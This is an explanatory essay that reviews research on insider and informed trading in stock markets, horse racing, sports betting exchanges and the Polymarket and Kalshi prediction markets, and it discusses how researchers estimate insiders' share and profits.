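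*Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) traced how tips passed between 622 people in 183 networks. In March 2007, for example, a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned that another company was about to buy the software firm Kronos. He told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day, and the cousin told four more people. When the deal became public nine days later, the group had gained $2.9 million. Across the sample, the median trader invested about $200,000 per tip and made about $72,000.

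The table gives Ahern's average returns from the day the original source learned the secret to the day of the announcement. A bet that the price would fall counts as a gain if it fell.

| Type of news | Events | Average return | Median return | Average trading days | Return on announcement day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials and approvals | 37 | 79.7% | 37.1% | 9 | 50.0% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 239 | 43.1% | 35.5% | 31 | 21.9% |
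| Earnings | 123 | 13.5% | 10.2% | 11 | 9.2% |
| All events | 465 | 34.9% | 23.3% | 21 | 18.9% |

The gap between mergers and earnings comes partly from the size of the price movements, but merger tips are also easier to use. According to a research summary from NYU Stern, a takeover target's share price almost always rises. Someone who knows about a deal therefore knows what to buy, and in 216 of Ahern's 219 acquisitions the insiders traded the target's shares. Someone who knows next week's earnings has to compare them with what investors expect.

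When the news was good, 49% of the total return came before the announcement, as the price rose towards its eventual level. Insiders caused only part of this run-up. Ahern found that returns were about 0.2 percentage points higher on days when insiders traded, and other things, such as merger rumours in the press, can also raise the price beforehand.

The two sets of cases give conflicting evidence on whether market makers notice informed trading. Akey and colleagues found that the spread traders actually paid widened slightly when the hackers were active, as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that quoted spreads were narrower than usual on days when insiders traded. One reason may be that an insider with a week can wait for a busy day, whereas the hackers had only a few hours. But Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found the same pattern when the tip arrived within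 three days of the news, so this can't be the full explanation. Some insiders may also post standing offers instead of accepting other people's, which tends to narrow the spread. A normal spread is therefore poor evidence that no insider is trading.

All these returns come from people the authorities caught, and most insiders probably escape. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimate that illegal trading precedes about one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements. They put the chance of prosecution at about 14% for both kinds of trading.

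Nobody can count undetected crimes directly, so Patel and Putniņš fitted two equations together. One gives the chance that someone trades illegally before an announcement, and the other gives the chance that the authorities prosecute if someone does. To separate the two chances, they used facts that come too late to influence the insider's decision, such as the number of prosecutions in the following year. They also used jumps in price and volume just before the announcement, which is less convincing because the insider's own trades help cause those jumps. The estimates are best treated as rough.

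Court records probably overstate insiders' average return, because the insiders who are caught are not a random sample. Regulators look for unusual price movements, large trades and large profits, and Ahern notes that the SEC judges its lawyers partly by the penalties they collect. Suppose half of all insiders gain 40% and the other half gain 5%. If the authorities catch 24% of the first group and 4% of the second, they catch 14% overall. The average return in the court records is then 35%, although the true average is 22.5%.

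The real bias may well run in the same direction. In prosecuted merger cases, the target's price rose by an average of 27.8% on the announcement day, compared with 15.9% in all other mergers. For earnings, the figures were 4.8% and 2.9%. These gaps partly reflect insiders' preference for valuable secrets, so they don't measure the bias alone. Insiders whose tips were wrong made no profit to attract an investigator, so they probably seldom appear in the records.

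Dollar profits in these samples are almost certainly too high. Percentage returns are harder to judge, because Ahern found that people who invested more earned lower percentages. Small traders who escaped prosecution might therefore have earned higher percentage returns than the large ones who were caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked for selection by separating cases that began with a whistleblower's tip, and found similar patterns in prices and volumes. This supports the patterns, but it doesn't show that the average return is typical.

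Evidence on company executives who trade their own employer's shares isn't limited to prosecuted cases, and it shows far smaller gains than the court records do. *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading* (Cziraki and Gider, 2021) found that the median insider earned $464 a year. A 2026 study by Hvide and Nielsen, summarised by Alpha Architect, found that shares bought by executives below the top level beat expectations by roughly 0.7% to 1% over a month.

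Most of these trades probably involve no secret. *Insiders' information advantage* (Contreras, Fidrmuc and Kozhan, 2025) compares executives' sales with those of short sellers, investors who bet on falling prices and have no access to company secrets. Since the US tightened its rules in 2002, executives have profited from selling mainly when short sellers were betting the same way. This suggests the executives were reacting to prices that looked too high after public news, as skilled outsiders do. Their returns therefore understate what a secret is worth, and the prosecuted insiders' returns probably overstate it.

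### From the news to the payoff

Someone who holds a binary contract only has to be right about what will happen, while someone who trades shares on a secret also has to be right about how the price will respond.

The size of the difference is easy to calculate for the students. If a market moves by *m* in a day and a trader gets the direction right with probability *h*, the expected return on a bet without borrowing is

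(2h − 1)m

With a movement of 1.5%, which is typical of the days in the experiment, the students' 51.5% accuracy gives an expected return of 0.045%, and the veterans' 63% gives 0.39%. Now suppose a contract on whether unemployment would fall costs 50 cents, and the front page reports a fall. Any student who could read the headline would double their money by buying the contract, without needing to borrow or to be skilled at choosing stakes.

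About 1,500 people played a version of the crystal ball game on Elm Wealth's website, without real money, and their median result was a loss of about 30%. Six of them replayed the game until they knew how both markets had moved on every day, and so knew the payoff of every bet. They then bet the maximum each time and multiplied their starting money by 70,575, slightly more than doubling it on each of the 15 days.

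For this reason the stock market results understate the edge of someone who knows the outcome of an event and can buy a contract on it. Merger tips come closest, since they nearly always give the direction of the price, but the insider still doesn't know exactly how far it will rise. This comparison applies to the return on each dollar, not to total profit. The median company in Ahern's sample had $13 million of its shares traded on a normal day, so an insider could invest $200,000 without attracting much notice. In a small prediction market, the same order could use up every offer.

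Unlike many insiders, the students and hackers also had information about outcomes that were already settled. The students' front pages described events that had already happened, and the hackers' press releases contained final figures. An official who knows about a planned military operation can still lose a bet on it, because bad weather or a change of mind can stop the operation. Insiders have the most reliable advantage when they have seen a result before it is published, like an accountant who knows who won an award.

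Some contracts still require traders to predict how people will react to the news. A contract on whether a share index will close above a certain level depends on how investors respond, so its holder is in much the same position as the students. Disputed wording can have a similar effect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if one country "invades" another, and an insider knows that commandos will land tonight and leave before morning. Whoever settles the contract must decide whether a raid counts as an invasion. If the chance of a yes is 80%, the insider's expected profit at a price of 17 cents falls from 83 cents to 63, which is still an excellent bet. At a price of 75 cents, it falls from 25 cents to 5, and the insider's profit depends almost entirely on guessing how "invades" will be interpreted.

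## How common are insiders in horse racing and sports betting?

A bet on a horse pays out like a binary contract. At odds of 8/1, a winning £1 bet returns £9, including the stake, which is the same rate of return as buying a contract that pays $1 for about 11 cents. Because races have clear results and public odds, they gave economists their first way to measure how much betting comes from insiders.

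### What the stable knew

In December 1982 the Sporting Life, a British racing newspaper, forecast odds of 8/1 for a horse called Mr Lucky at Newton Abbot. Bettors staked so much on him that the odds were 11/4 by the start of the race, equivalent to a prediction-market price of 27 cents, and he won. He had not finished in the first four in any of his previous six races. The sports historian Wray Vamplew tells the story in Property Chronicle's *Taking the Inside Track* (2018). He presumes that the stable had held the horse back in those races and that somebody knew it would now let him run freely.

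The economist Nicholas Crafts studied insider betting on horse races in 1985. According to Whelan's (2024) summary in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, many trainers were poorly paid and topped up their wages by gambling. Their best opportunities were horses that had never raced or were returning from injury, because the public had little information about them.

Crafts compared the newspaper's forecasts with the starting prices (the odds when the race began) for every race in Britain over four months. For 2,280 of 16,769 runners, or 13.6%, the implied probability had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. This is only an upper limit on how many runners had suspicious changes of that size, because some changes were in the wrong direction to suggest insider betting, and a forecast can also be wrong because it rained overnight or the journalist misjudged the horse. Bettors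 may also copy one another, which Law and Peel (2002) examined in *Insider Trading, Herding Behaviour and Market Plungers in the British Horse–race Betting*.

*The Impact of Insider Trading on Forecasting in a Bookmakers' Horse Betting* (Schnytzer, Lamers and Makropoulou, 2009) describes a well-rehearsed betting method used by Australian insiders, called the plunge. An insider sent several agents to different bookmakers to back the same horse at the same moment. One agent was usually not enough, because bookmakers could refuse bets above a limit that was rarely more than $1,000.

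The insider also had to decide when to send the agents in. Waiting risked a leak, but betting early meant accepting opening odds that included a large margin for the bookmaker. Schnytzer and Shilony (2002) modelled this choice in *On the timing of inside trades in a betting market* and found that no single moment is best, and that insiders should choose the time partly at random.

### What the bets earned

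None of these studies tracks an insider's betting account, so the profits are estimates based on odds. Anyone who backed Mr Lucky at 8/1 in effect paid 11 cents for a $1 contract that the market later priced at 27 cents. Starting prices include the bookmaker's margin, so his true chance of winning may have been nearer 22%. The expected return would still be about 100%.

Most plunges were much smaller. Schnytzer and his colleagues counted any fall in the odds as a plunge and found 13,852 among 45,296 runners in the 1997–98 Australian season. The average plunge raised a horse's price by 18%. Melbourne bookmakers' margins were around 20% in those years, so someone who bet just before an average plunge would roughly have broken even, and insiders needed larger plunges to make money.

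*Inside Information in a Betting Market* (Schnytzer and Shilony, 1995) provides some direct evidence that inside information helped bettors. It compares two groups of Australian bettors who were isolated from each other, one with second-hand exposure to inside information and one with none. The exposed group bet differently and earned higher payoffs, and its betting was useful for predicting results.

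Late changes in the odds also contain information. *Just How Serious Is Insider Trading?* (Coleman, 2007) examined 3,540 races in Melbourne between 1996 and 2004. The last change in a bookmaker's odds was downward for 44% of winners, compared with 28% of all runners. Races averaged 11 runners, so a horse whose odds had just fallen won about 14% of the time, compared with 9% for all runners.

Most of the profit had gone by the start of the race. Schnytzer and his colleagues simulated a $1 bet on the favourite in each of 4,017 races, at the starting price. When they picked the favourite from opening odds alone, they lost 10.2%. When they also used plunges in the odds and their estimates of insider trading, they lost 7.1%. Falling odds also don't show who was betting, because a skilled outsider who studied videos of old races could have caused the same movement as a stable lad.

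### Reading insiders from the odds

Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, looked for insiders in the level of the odds instead. In his model, bookmakers recover their losses to insiders from ordinary customers, as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer does. He therefore estimated the share of insiders from the bookmaker's margin.

In his model, a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders, who know which horse will win. The other bettors each feel certain that a particular horse will win, and the share of them who back each horse equals its true chance of winning, *p*. The bookmaker knows every horse's chance but can't tell which customers are insiders.

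Suppose two horses have chances of 90% and 10%, bettors stake $100 in total, and *z* is 2%. The bookmaker has to pay out on $88.20 of ordinary bets if the favourite wins and $9.80 if the longshot wins, plus $2 of insiders' bets in either case. Insiders' bets make up 2% of the winning money on the favourite but 17% on the longshot, so the bookmaker needs more protection on the longshot.

If bookmakers make no profit, the best price for horse *i*, meaning the cost of a bet that returns $1, is

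πᵢ = √(pᵢ[z + (1 − z)pᵢ]) × S

where *S* is the sum of the same square root over all the horses. In the example the favourite costs 91.0 cents and the longshot 11.0. Each is about a cent too dear, but that cent costs backers of the favourite about 1% of their stake and backers of the longshot about 9%. Bettors do lose more on longshots in many real markets, and economists call this the favourite-longshot bias.

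The two prices add up to $1.019. Without insiders they would add up to exactly $1, so the excess contains the information about *z*. For *N* evenly matched horses the formula becomes very simple:

total of the prices = 1 + z(N − 1)

Real horses aren't evenly matched, but a computer can search for the value of *z* that makes the horses' true chances add up to 100%. Michael Cain, David Law and David Peel developed this method for single races, while Shin had used a regression to estimate an average across races.

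Shin applied his method to 136 British races from 1991 and found that about 2% of the money came from insiders. Leighton Vaughan Williams and David Paton analysed more than 5,000 horses from the 1992 flat season, Times Higher Education reported. According to Coleman, they put the figure at 2.1% in lower-grade races and a third of that in high-grade handicaps, which the press covers closely. Cain and his co-authors found between 1.9% and 7.8% across eight sports, and Coleman found 2.2% for Melbourne's bookmakers.

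### A margin mistaken for insiders

These studies all assume that bookmakers pay out everything they take in, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Whelan points out that Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, kept 10.7% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. Even if competition leaves bookmakers no profit, they have to keep some of the stakes to pay for staff and advertising.

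His simplest case is a match between two equal players with no insiders. The bookmaker prices each player at 52.5 cents, so the prices add up to $1.05 and a winning $1 bet returns about $1.905. Bettors stake $50 on each player. Whoever wins, the bookmaker pays out $95.24 and keeps $4.76.

Shin's formula assumes the bookmaker keeps none of the $4.76, so it attributes the money to insiders. If $5 of the $100 came from people who knew the winner, and the other $95 were split equally between the two outcomes, the winning bets would total $52.50 and return exactly $100 at the same odds. The formula therefore gives *z* = 5%, even though no bettor in the example has inside information.

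Whelan calculated *z* for 84,230 European football matches, where it averaged 3.5%, and about 56,000 professional tennis matches, where it averaged 5.9%. Across matches, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the bookmaker's margin (0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis). The football estimates were lowest in the English Premier League, at 2.4%, and highest in the fourth tier of Scottish football, at 4.7%.

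Inside information may well be easier to find about a small Scottish club. But bookmakers also take fewer bets on its matches, so research costs more per pound staked and rival bookmakers have less reason to compete. Either effect would raise the bookmakers' margin, and therefore *z*.

The estimates depend on little besides the margin and the number of outcomes. The formula for evenly matched contestants, which divides the margin by one less than the number of outcomes, nearly reproduces the published figures.

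| Market | Outcomes | Margin | Margin ÷ (outcomes − 1) | Published *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 2 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| European football | 3 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Melbourne racing, bookmakers | 11 on average | 20% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Melbourne racing, Tote | 11 on average | 20% | 2.0% | about 2% |

Tennis appears to have more insiders than football, despite its smaller margin, because a tennis match can't end in a draw.

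The last row should have raised doubts about Shin's *z* long before Whelan did. The Tote is a betting pool that deducted about 17% of all stakes, equivalent to prices that total 1.20, and divided the rest among the winners. Nobody at the Tote sets odds to guard against insiders, so *z* should be zero there. But Coleman (2007), in *Measurement of insider trading in wagering markets*, applied the formula to 1,796 races and obtained almost the same 2% for the Tote as for the bookmakers.

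Shin's original study is partly defensible because he found that margins rose with the number of runners. His model predicts this, and an ordinary profit margin wouldn't necessarily rise that way. But Whelan shows that bookmakers can profitably offer worse odds on longshots whenever bettors disagree about the horses' chances, even without insiders. Larger fields contain more longshots, so this could also make the margin grow.

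In the model in Whelan's *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025), even a small share of insiders would force bookmakers to cut the odds so far that ordinary customers stopped betting, much as trade stops in Glosten and Milgrom's market. This suggests that insiders are rare, since ordinary customers do still bet, but the model's bookmaker sets odds once and then accepts every bet. Real bookmakers, as Whelan notes, change their odds as money comes in and limit the stakes of customers who keep winning, so they could probably survive more insiders than his model allows.

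### Two per cent or thirty?

Schnytzer and his colleagues estimated a far higher figure for Australia, between 26% and 33% of all trading, depending on how they weighted the horses. They treated a bookmaker's opening odds as an option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy at a fixed price. An insider uses the option by betting if the horse's true chance turns out to be better than the odds imply, and otherwise keeps the money. They simulated 1,000 random paths for each horse's true chance and averaged the option's final value.

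This method avoids Shin's formula but assumes that the information arriving after the opening odds is inside information. Some of it must be public, such as a change in the weather, and some must come from skilled outsiders. The estimate is also very sensitive to the details of the method, and rose to about 60% when *Pricing Decisions and Insider Trading in Horse Betting Markets* relaxed some of the assumptions and allowed betting at several times.

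Schnytzer (2007), *The Inside Track*, disputed the lower figure. Insider betting on horses is legal in Melbourne's bookmaker market, and Schnytzer argued that if it came to only 2% there, it would be trivial everywhere else. He also doubted that Shin had any firsthand experience of horses.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an insider. John Fingleton and Patrick Waldron observed in 1996 that Shin's model gives the same odds for a few well-informed insiders as for a larger number of less informed ones. If 2% of the money comes from bettors who always know the winner, the odds are the same as if 20% comes from bettors who know it one time in ten and otherwise bet like everyone else. Stable staff, who know that a horse is fit but not that it will win, are much closer to the second group.

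That version is easier to test, because such bettors should be rich. Whelan calculates that someone who knew the winner of one football match in ten, and guessed the rest, would have earned about 11% per bet. On this reading, his average *z* of 3.5% means that 35% of the money staked on football came from people that successful. By comparison, StarLizard, the betting firm run by the gambler Tony Bloom, reportedly aims for a return of 1% to 3%.

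So the older estimates don't show how many insiders there are in football or racing. Some of the comparisons are more reliable. *The Relationship between Two Indicators of Insider Trading in British Racetrack Betting* (Cain, Law and Peel, 2001) found that *z* was related to plunges in the odds, which Crafts had proposed as a sign of insiders for separate reasons. Insiders would produce such a relationship, but it may also arise because obscure races have both higher margins and less accurate early odds. The best evidence is still that people who bet late on races pick winners more often than chance. This indicates informed betting, some of it probably by insiders, but doesn't show what share of it is theirs.

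### Horses that run to lose

Since 2000, British gamblers have been able to bet against a horse on exchanges such as Betfair, so insiders can also profit from knowing that a horse will lose. A single jockey can make a horse lose, whereas fixing a race so that one horse wins takes the cooperation of other jockeys. In a 2012 case, a jockey jumped off the favourite while leading a race at Musselburgh, after people connected with the horse had bet against it.

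Favourites are the natural choice for such a fraud. A bettor who knows a horse will lose doubles the money staked by betting against it when its price is 50 cents, but earns only about 5% when its price is 5 cents.

To find out whether the known cases were isolated, Brown and Yang (2015), in *Have Betting Exchanges Corrupted Horse Racing?*, reconstructed more than 60 million trades on 9,560 British races in 2013 and 2014. They reasoned that makers who feared fixers would demand better odds when accepting bets against a horse, so horses would win more often than the prices of those bets implied. But horses won about as often as the prices implied, whether the bets were for or against them. The result was the same in races with little betting and for horses that attracted unusually heavy bets against them.

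Brown and Yang acknowledge that their test could miss much cheating. If one race in ten had one fixed horse among ten runners, only one horse in a hundred would be affected, which is too few to show up in average prices. Their results make widespread fixing unlikely but don't rule out a few dozen fixed races.

Other evidence suggests that more than a small group of Betfair's customers have useful information. *Information in Speculative Markets* found that prices remained almost as accurate after the exchange imposed an extra charge on its most profitable customers in 2011.

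### A few seconds ahead of the television

Exchanges also let people bet during a match, when information may stay private for only seconds. Television pictures take time to encode and transmit, so a spectator at the ground sees each point before viewers at home do. Suppose a point raises a player's chance of winning from 60% to 68%. A spectator who buys at 60 cents before market makers change their offers gains 8 cents a contract, and can try again on the next point. The spectator is like Kelly's gambler with a private wire, though learning one point early is worth much less than learning the result of a whole game.

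*Evidence of in-play insider trading on a UK betting exchange* (Brown, 2012) looked for such bettors in the 2008 Wimbledon men's final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. Betfair customers staked £28 million on Nadal and £21 million on Federer. For each of 36,752 seconds, Brown measured the spread between the best prices for betting on and against each player.

| Period | Average spread, Nadal | Average spread, Federer |
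|---|---|---|
| Before play and during rain | 0.38 cents | 0.32 cents |
| During play | 0.61 cents | 0.62 cents |
| During tie-breaks | 0.98 cents | 1.31 cents |
| Five minutes after a tie-break | 0.52 cents | 0.46 cents |

Makers widened their spreads when points mattered most, as they should if some takers can see the points first. Spreads were narrow after tie-breaks, which is evidence against the explanation that makers feared people who were better at working out what a tie-break meant for the match. In that case, makers should have stayed cautious after the tie-break, when that analysis could begin. The pattern remained after Brown controlled for the amount of money on offer and the spread a moment earlier.

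Brown calls the evidence circumstantial, since it shows what makers feared without identifying who traded. Makers might also widen their spreads in a tie-break simply because prices jump with every point and an offer can go out of date before they cancel it. The detailed results come from one match, although three earlier matches in the tournament gave similar results.

These bettors are also unusual insiders, because thousands of people in the stadium saw the same point. Their advantage is closer to a skilled outsider's speed than to secret information from a stable, though a market maker loses the same 8 cents in either case.

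Betfair tried to protect makers by giving them between one and five seconds to cancel an offer after someone accepted it, depending on its estimate of the television delay. Brown's results suggest that makers thought this was too short. The BBC showed the final on terrestrial television, which was noticeably faster than satellite. Most other tennis was available only by satellite, so spectators at those matches would have had a longer head start.

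## How much have informed traders won on Polymarket and Kalshi?

Polymarket's public ledger lets researchers add up what each wallet won, whereas economists who studied horse racing had to work from the odds because bettors' accounts are private. Three groups of researchers did this for Polymarket in 2026 and put suspicious profits at $143 million, $29 million and, for military markets alone, $8 million. The totals differ mostly because the groups counted different things. All three also picked their suspects partly by whether they had won, which makes it hard to tell how much of the money came from luck.

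### Five signals and $143 million

Mitts and Ofir examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They gave each pairing of a wallet with a market a score based on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the trader's own history
- how profitable it was
- how close to the event the trader placed it
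- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

They scored pairings instead of wallets because an insider may have a secret about one event and none about the next.

The 210,718 flagged pairings won 69.9% of the time. A win rate means little without the prices paid, since anyone who buys fairly priced contracts at 70 cents will win 70% of the time. The bigger problem is that profitability is one of the five signals in the score, so winning pairings are more likely to be flagged.

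Suppose 1,000 people each stake $1,000 on a fairly priced 50-cent contract, and none of them has any information about the outcome. About 500 win $1,000 and 500 lose $1,000. If a screen flags 300 of the winners and 130 of the losers, the flagged bettors have a win rate of 69.8% and a combined profit of $170,000, even though the 1,000 bettors together made nothing. A screen that is 2.3 times as likely to flag winners as losers can produce the win rate Mitts and Ofir report without any informed traders.

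Mitts and Ofir checked their result with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what chance alone would produce. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the win rates in the shuffled data. This deals with the problem if they shuffled the outcomes first, then recalculated everyone's profits and applied the screen again, because the shuffled data would also be full of lucky winners. If they only compared the flagged bets with randomly chosen ones, the example above would show a gap of about 20 points even though both groups know equally little. Mitts and Ofir don't say in their summary which version they ran.

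The 60 standard deviations are also less impressive than they sound, because with 210,718 independent bets, one standard deviation of the win rate is only about 0.1 percentage points. A gap of six or seven points would therefore be enough to reach 60. The bets aren't independent either, since thousands of them can depend on one election. Even a perfect permutation test would only rule out chance and couldn't distinguish an insider from a skilled outsider.

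Harry Crane, a statistics professor at Rutgers University, made a similar criticism in Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026). He said the ranking depended too heavily on profit, so a winning bet ranked as far more suspicious than an identical losing bet.

Most of the 20 highest-ranked trades, which made about $16 million between them, were bets on the 2024 US election. Nobody had inside knowledge of how 150 million people would vote. Mitts told Business Insider that he and Ofir usually write "informed" instead of "insider" for this reason. They write in their study that they kept the election bets so that nobody could accuse them of adjusting their method to get a particular answer. Mitts told Columbia Law School that some election traders had built detailed models of individual counties, and that he would count the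 models' results as nonpublic information. Those traders are skilled outsiders by the definitions used here.

If all of the nearly 50,000 wallets had flagged trades, they averaged more than four each. That also fits regular traders better than people with a single secret, although someone with one secret could trade in several markets about the same event. A trade that closely matches one in an Israeli criminal case ranked only 3,662nd.

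Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million a conservative lower bound, but it also includes the profits of skilled outsiders, lucky gamblers and perhaps hedgers who lost as much elsewhere, so insiders may have earned less. They probably also missed some insiders, because they counted only purchases, left out positions below $500, and couldn't detect insiders who kept their bets small.

### Luck and skill in 1.72 million accounts

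*Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026), which covers $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, separates luck from skill more carefully. Its test replays an account's history with random buying and selling. For example, an account that bets the same amount on ten separate 50-cent contracts has to win at least nine to pass, because random betting wins eight or more 5.5% of the time and nine or more only 1.1%.

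An account whose bets vary in size can fail the test despite a huge win. Reversing a bet turns a $400,000 profit into a $400,000 loss, whatever the price was. If an account made $400,000 on one event and bet about $1,000 on each of nine others, half of the replays will include the same $400,000 profit, so the account can pass only if its nine small bets also did unusually well. This probably helps explain why only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, as ForkLog reported.

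If nobody on Polymarket had any skill, up to 5% of accounts would pass by luck, which is more than the 3.14% that did pass. The comparison is a little unfair, since many accounts traded too rarely to have any chance of passing. Still, the 3.14% alone doesn't show that anyone was skilled.

Testing the accounts a second time gives much better evidence. The researchers classified accounts on one set of events, then tested them again on events they had set aside at random. Nechepurenko reports that 44% of the accounts that passed the first test also passed the second, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual fund managers. By luck alone, no more than about 5% would have passed again. So at least two-fifths of the accounts that passed the first test probably had a real advantage, and the share is higher if skilled accounts sometimes fail the second test.

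That estimate may be too high, because separate events can have a common cause. A trader who backed Republicans in 20 contests in 2024 may have had one correct opinion, but the test counts it as 20 decisions. Since the researchers divided the events at random rather than by date, the same opinion could have helped the trader's account pass twice.

Passing the test doesn't necessarily show a talent for forecasting, either. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova found that traders who were right more often were not more profitable, because they tended to buy after the price had adjusted. Taking positions early and using patient orders mattered more.

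An account that trades on only one event can't pass the test, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find the 1,950 suspected insiders. An account had to open within a week before the event, trade on nothing else and make at least $1,000. The profit requirement creates the same difficulty as Mitts and Ofir's profitability signal. They found that the suspects' net buying strongly predicted the outcomes of events, but this is almost true by definition, because an account usually had to back the winning side to become a suspect.

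A better check would be to count the accounts that fit the same description but lost at least $1,000. If the accounts bet at around 50 cents and as many lost as won, luck could explain most of the winners. Nechepurenko also suggests innocent explanations for some suspects, who may be newcomers attracted by a famous event, people who open accounts to collect promotional rewards, or traders who use a new account for each bet to protect their privacy.

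The rule picks out an account that made $409,882 on Maduro's removal, within about a dollar of the profit that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke. This one match is good evidence that the rule can catch insiders, but it doesn't show how many of the other accounts it flags belong to insiders.

### Longshot bets on military action

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, studied purchases of cheap contracts instead of whole accounts. Its report *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The collective counted a longshot bet whenever one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less, and found 66,425 such bets.

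| Type of market | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What politicians will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

If prices are fair, a large group of equal bets should win at a rate equal to their average price. For example, if the average price is 20 cents, 20% of the bets should win. If no bet costs more than 35 cents, the fair win rate can't exceed 35% and is usually lower.

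Le found that prices in political markets are too close to 50 cents, so cheap contracts tend to win less often than their prices imply. This makes the 51.8% harder to explain. Military markets did not follow the same pattern, and insiders are one plausible cause.

Chance could still account for much of it, because many bets depend on the same event. When the US bombed Iran on a Saturday in June 2025, contracts on a strike by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday all paid out. Nineteen longshot bets won because of that one decision. If the 51.8% depends largely on a few heavily traded attacks, calling off one or two of them would have made it much lower.

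Some winners were probably skilled outsiders. Someone who tracked aircraft or read the news a minute before other traders could have bought at 30 cents without inside information. Others may win by reading the contract carefully. In April 2026, after the study's data end, US special forces entered Iran to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter. Nechepurenko says the price of a contract on US forces entering the country fell almost to zero because traders thought a rescue wouldn't count, but the contract later paid out. Anyone who bought it cheaply after the raid had correctly predicted how a public event would be interpreted.

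The collective offers two further signs of insider trading, but neither is as independent as it looks. One is the timing of winning bets. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods. But when a market closes before its deadline, it is usually because the event has happened, so anyone who had just bought a cheap yes contract has won, with or without inside information. The closing time is also when Polymarket settled the market, which may be well after the first news reports.

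The other sign is the share of wallets that won at least 90% of their longshot bets, which was 18% in markets decided by institutions, such as armies and central banks, and 11% in markets decided by the public. A wallet that makes one bet and wins has a perfect record, so this share tends to rise whenever longshots win more often. It therefore adds little to the evidence from win rates.

Those win rates also suggest that the anomaly is specific to military action, not general to institutional decisions. Longshot bets won 27.6% of the time in markets decided by institutions, not far above the 23.5% in markets decided by the public. The first figure includes military markets, so the rate for the other institutional markets must be even lower.

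Military contracts are also well suited to someone who knows the date of an attack. The collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Contracts covering more than a week cost 43 cents on average, while those for a single day cost 10 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet earned a profit of about $1,325 on the longer contracts and $9,000 on the single-day ones. The public is less likely to win a bet on a single day, but an insider who knows the day can earn the larger profit without that added risk.

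In a follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the collective tried to identify likely insiders among 12,355 wallets that had placed longshot bets. It called 556 of them "Orcas" because they concentrated on one or two types of market and won at least three-quarters of their longshot bets. The 152 Orcas active in military markets had won more than $8 million. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) gives their win rate as 97.2%.

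That figure is much less informative than the 51.8%, since the group included only wallets with a win rate of at least 75%. Luck alone could produce a group of this size. If 4,000 of the wallets had each placed one longshot bet, and 14% of those bets won, about 560 wallets would have had a perfect record.

The facts that the collective didn't use to select the group are more useful. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, according to its press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. They were also more likely than other longshot bettors to convert their winnings into ordinary money. This suggests that many of them came to Polymarket for a particular bet, as insiders might, but so might newcomers following a war in the news.

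### Price movements on Kalshi

Nobody outside Kalshi can repeat these studies on its customers, because the public records don't show which trades belong to the same person. Researchers can measure how prices respond to trades and how much takers and makers earn as groups, but not what any one trader won.

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to compare two types of market. "Single-name" markets are about one person or company, for example, whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl. "Broad-based" markets are about subjects such as inflation or a share index, where few people are likely to have decisive inside information.

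If some takers know the outcome, their buying should push the price further, and the price should stay there. Bartlett and O'Hara measured how far the price moved for a given excess of purchases over sales, known as Kyle's lambda after the model described earlier. Lambda was significantly higher in single-name markets, and the price movements were almost entirely permanent in both types of market. When they looked only at the busiest markets, the difference in lambda shrank by about 70% but remained statistically significant, which suggests that low liquidity explains part of it.

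This is good evidence that single-name markets attract more informed trading. It doesn't show how much of that trading comes from insiders, since someone who studies a company closely would move the price in the same way.

Makers earned 1.91 cents a contract in single-name markets and only 0.82 cents in broad-based ones, although they should do worse where takers know more. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to takers who buy yes too often. In single-name markets, takers bought yes in 60% of trades, but only 31% of trades were in markets that settled yes. Makers' gains from these takers more than covered their losses to informed traders. Across both types of market, the figures imply that makers earned about $37 million before fees between July 2021 and March 2026.

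The makers' accounts can be used to set a rough limit on insider profits in a single market. In February 2026, Kalshi customers traded 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Some of those who bet against it had reportedly heard about his plans through his stepson. Takers who bought yes paid an average of 19 cents each for 518,000 contracts and lost all of it, about $98,000. Makers won $29,274 of this, so takers who bought no must have won the other $69,000. Insiders therefore won at most about $69,000, unless they also posted standing offers and so count as makers.

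Makers lost more to people who simply listened carefully. One Kalshi contract was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. When an executive said "Warner Brothers", the price of "yes" rose to about 90 cents. Everyone on the call had heard the same words, but some traders realised that the rules required the exact phrase. They bought "no" for the next 40 minutes, and makers lost $75,754 on the market.

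### Insiders' share of the profits

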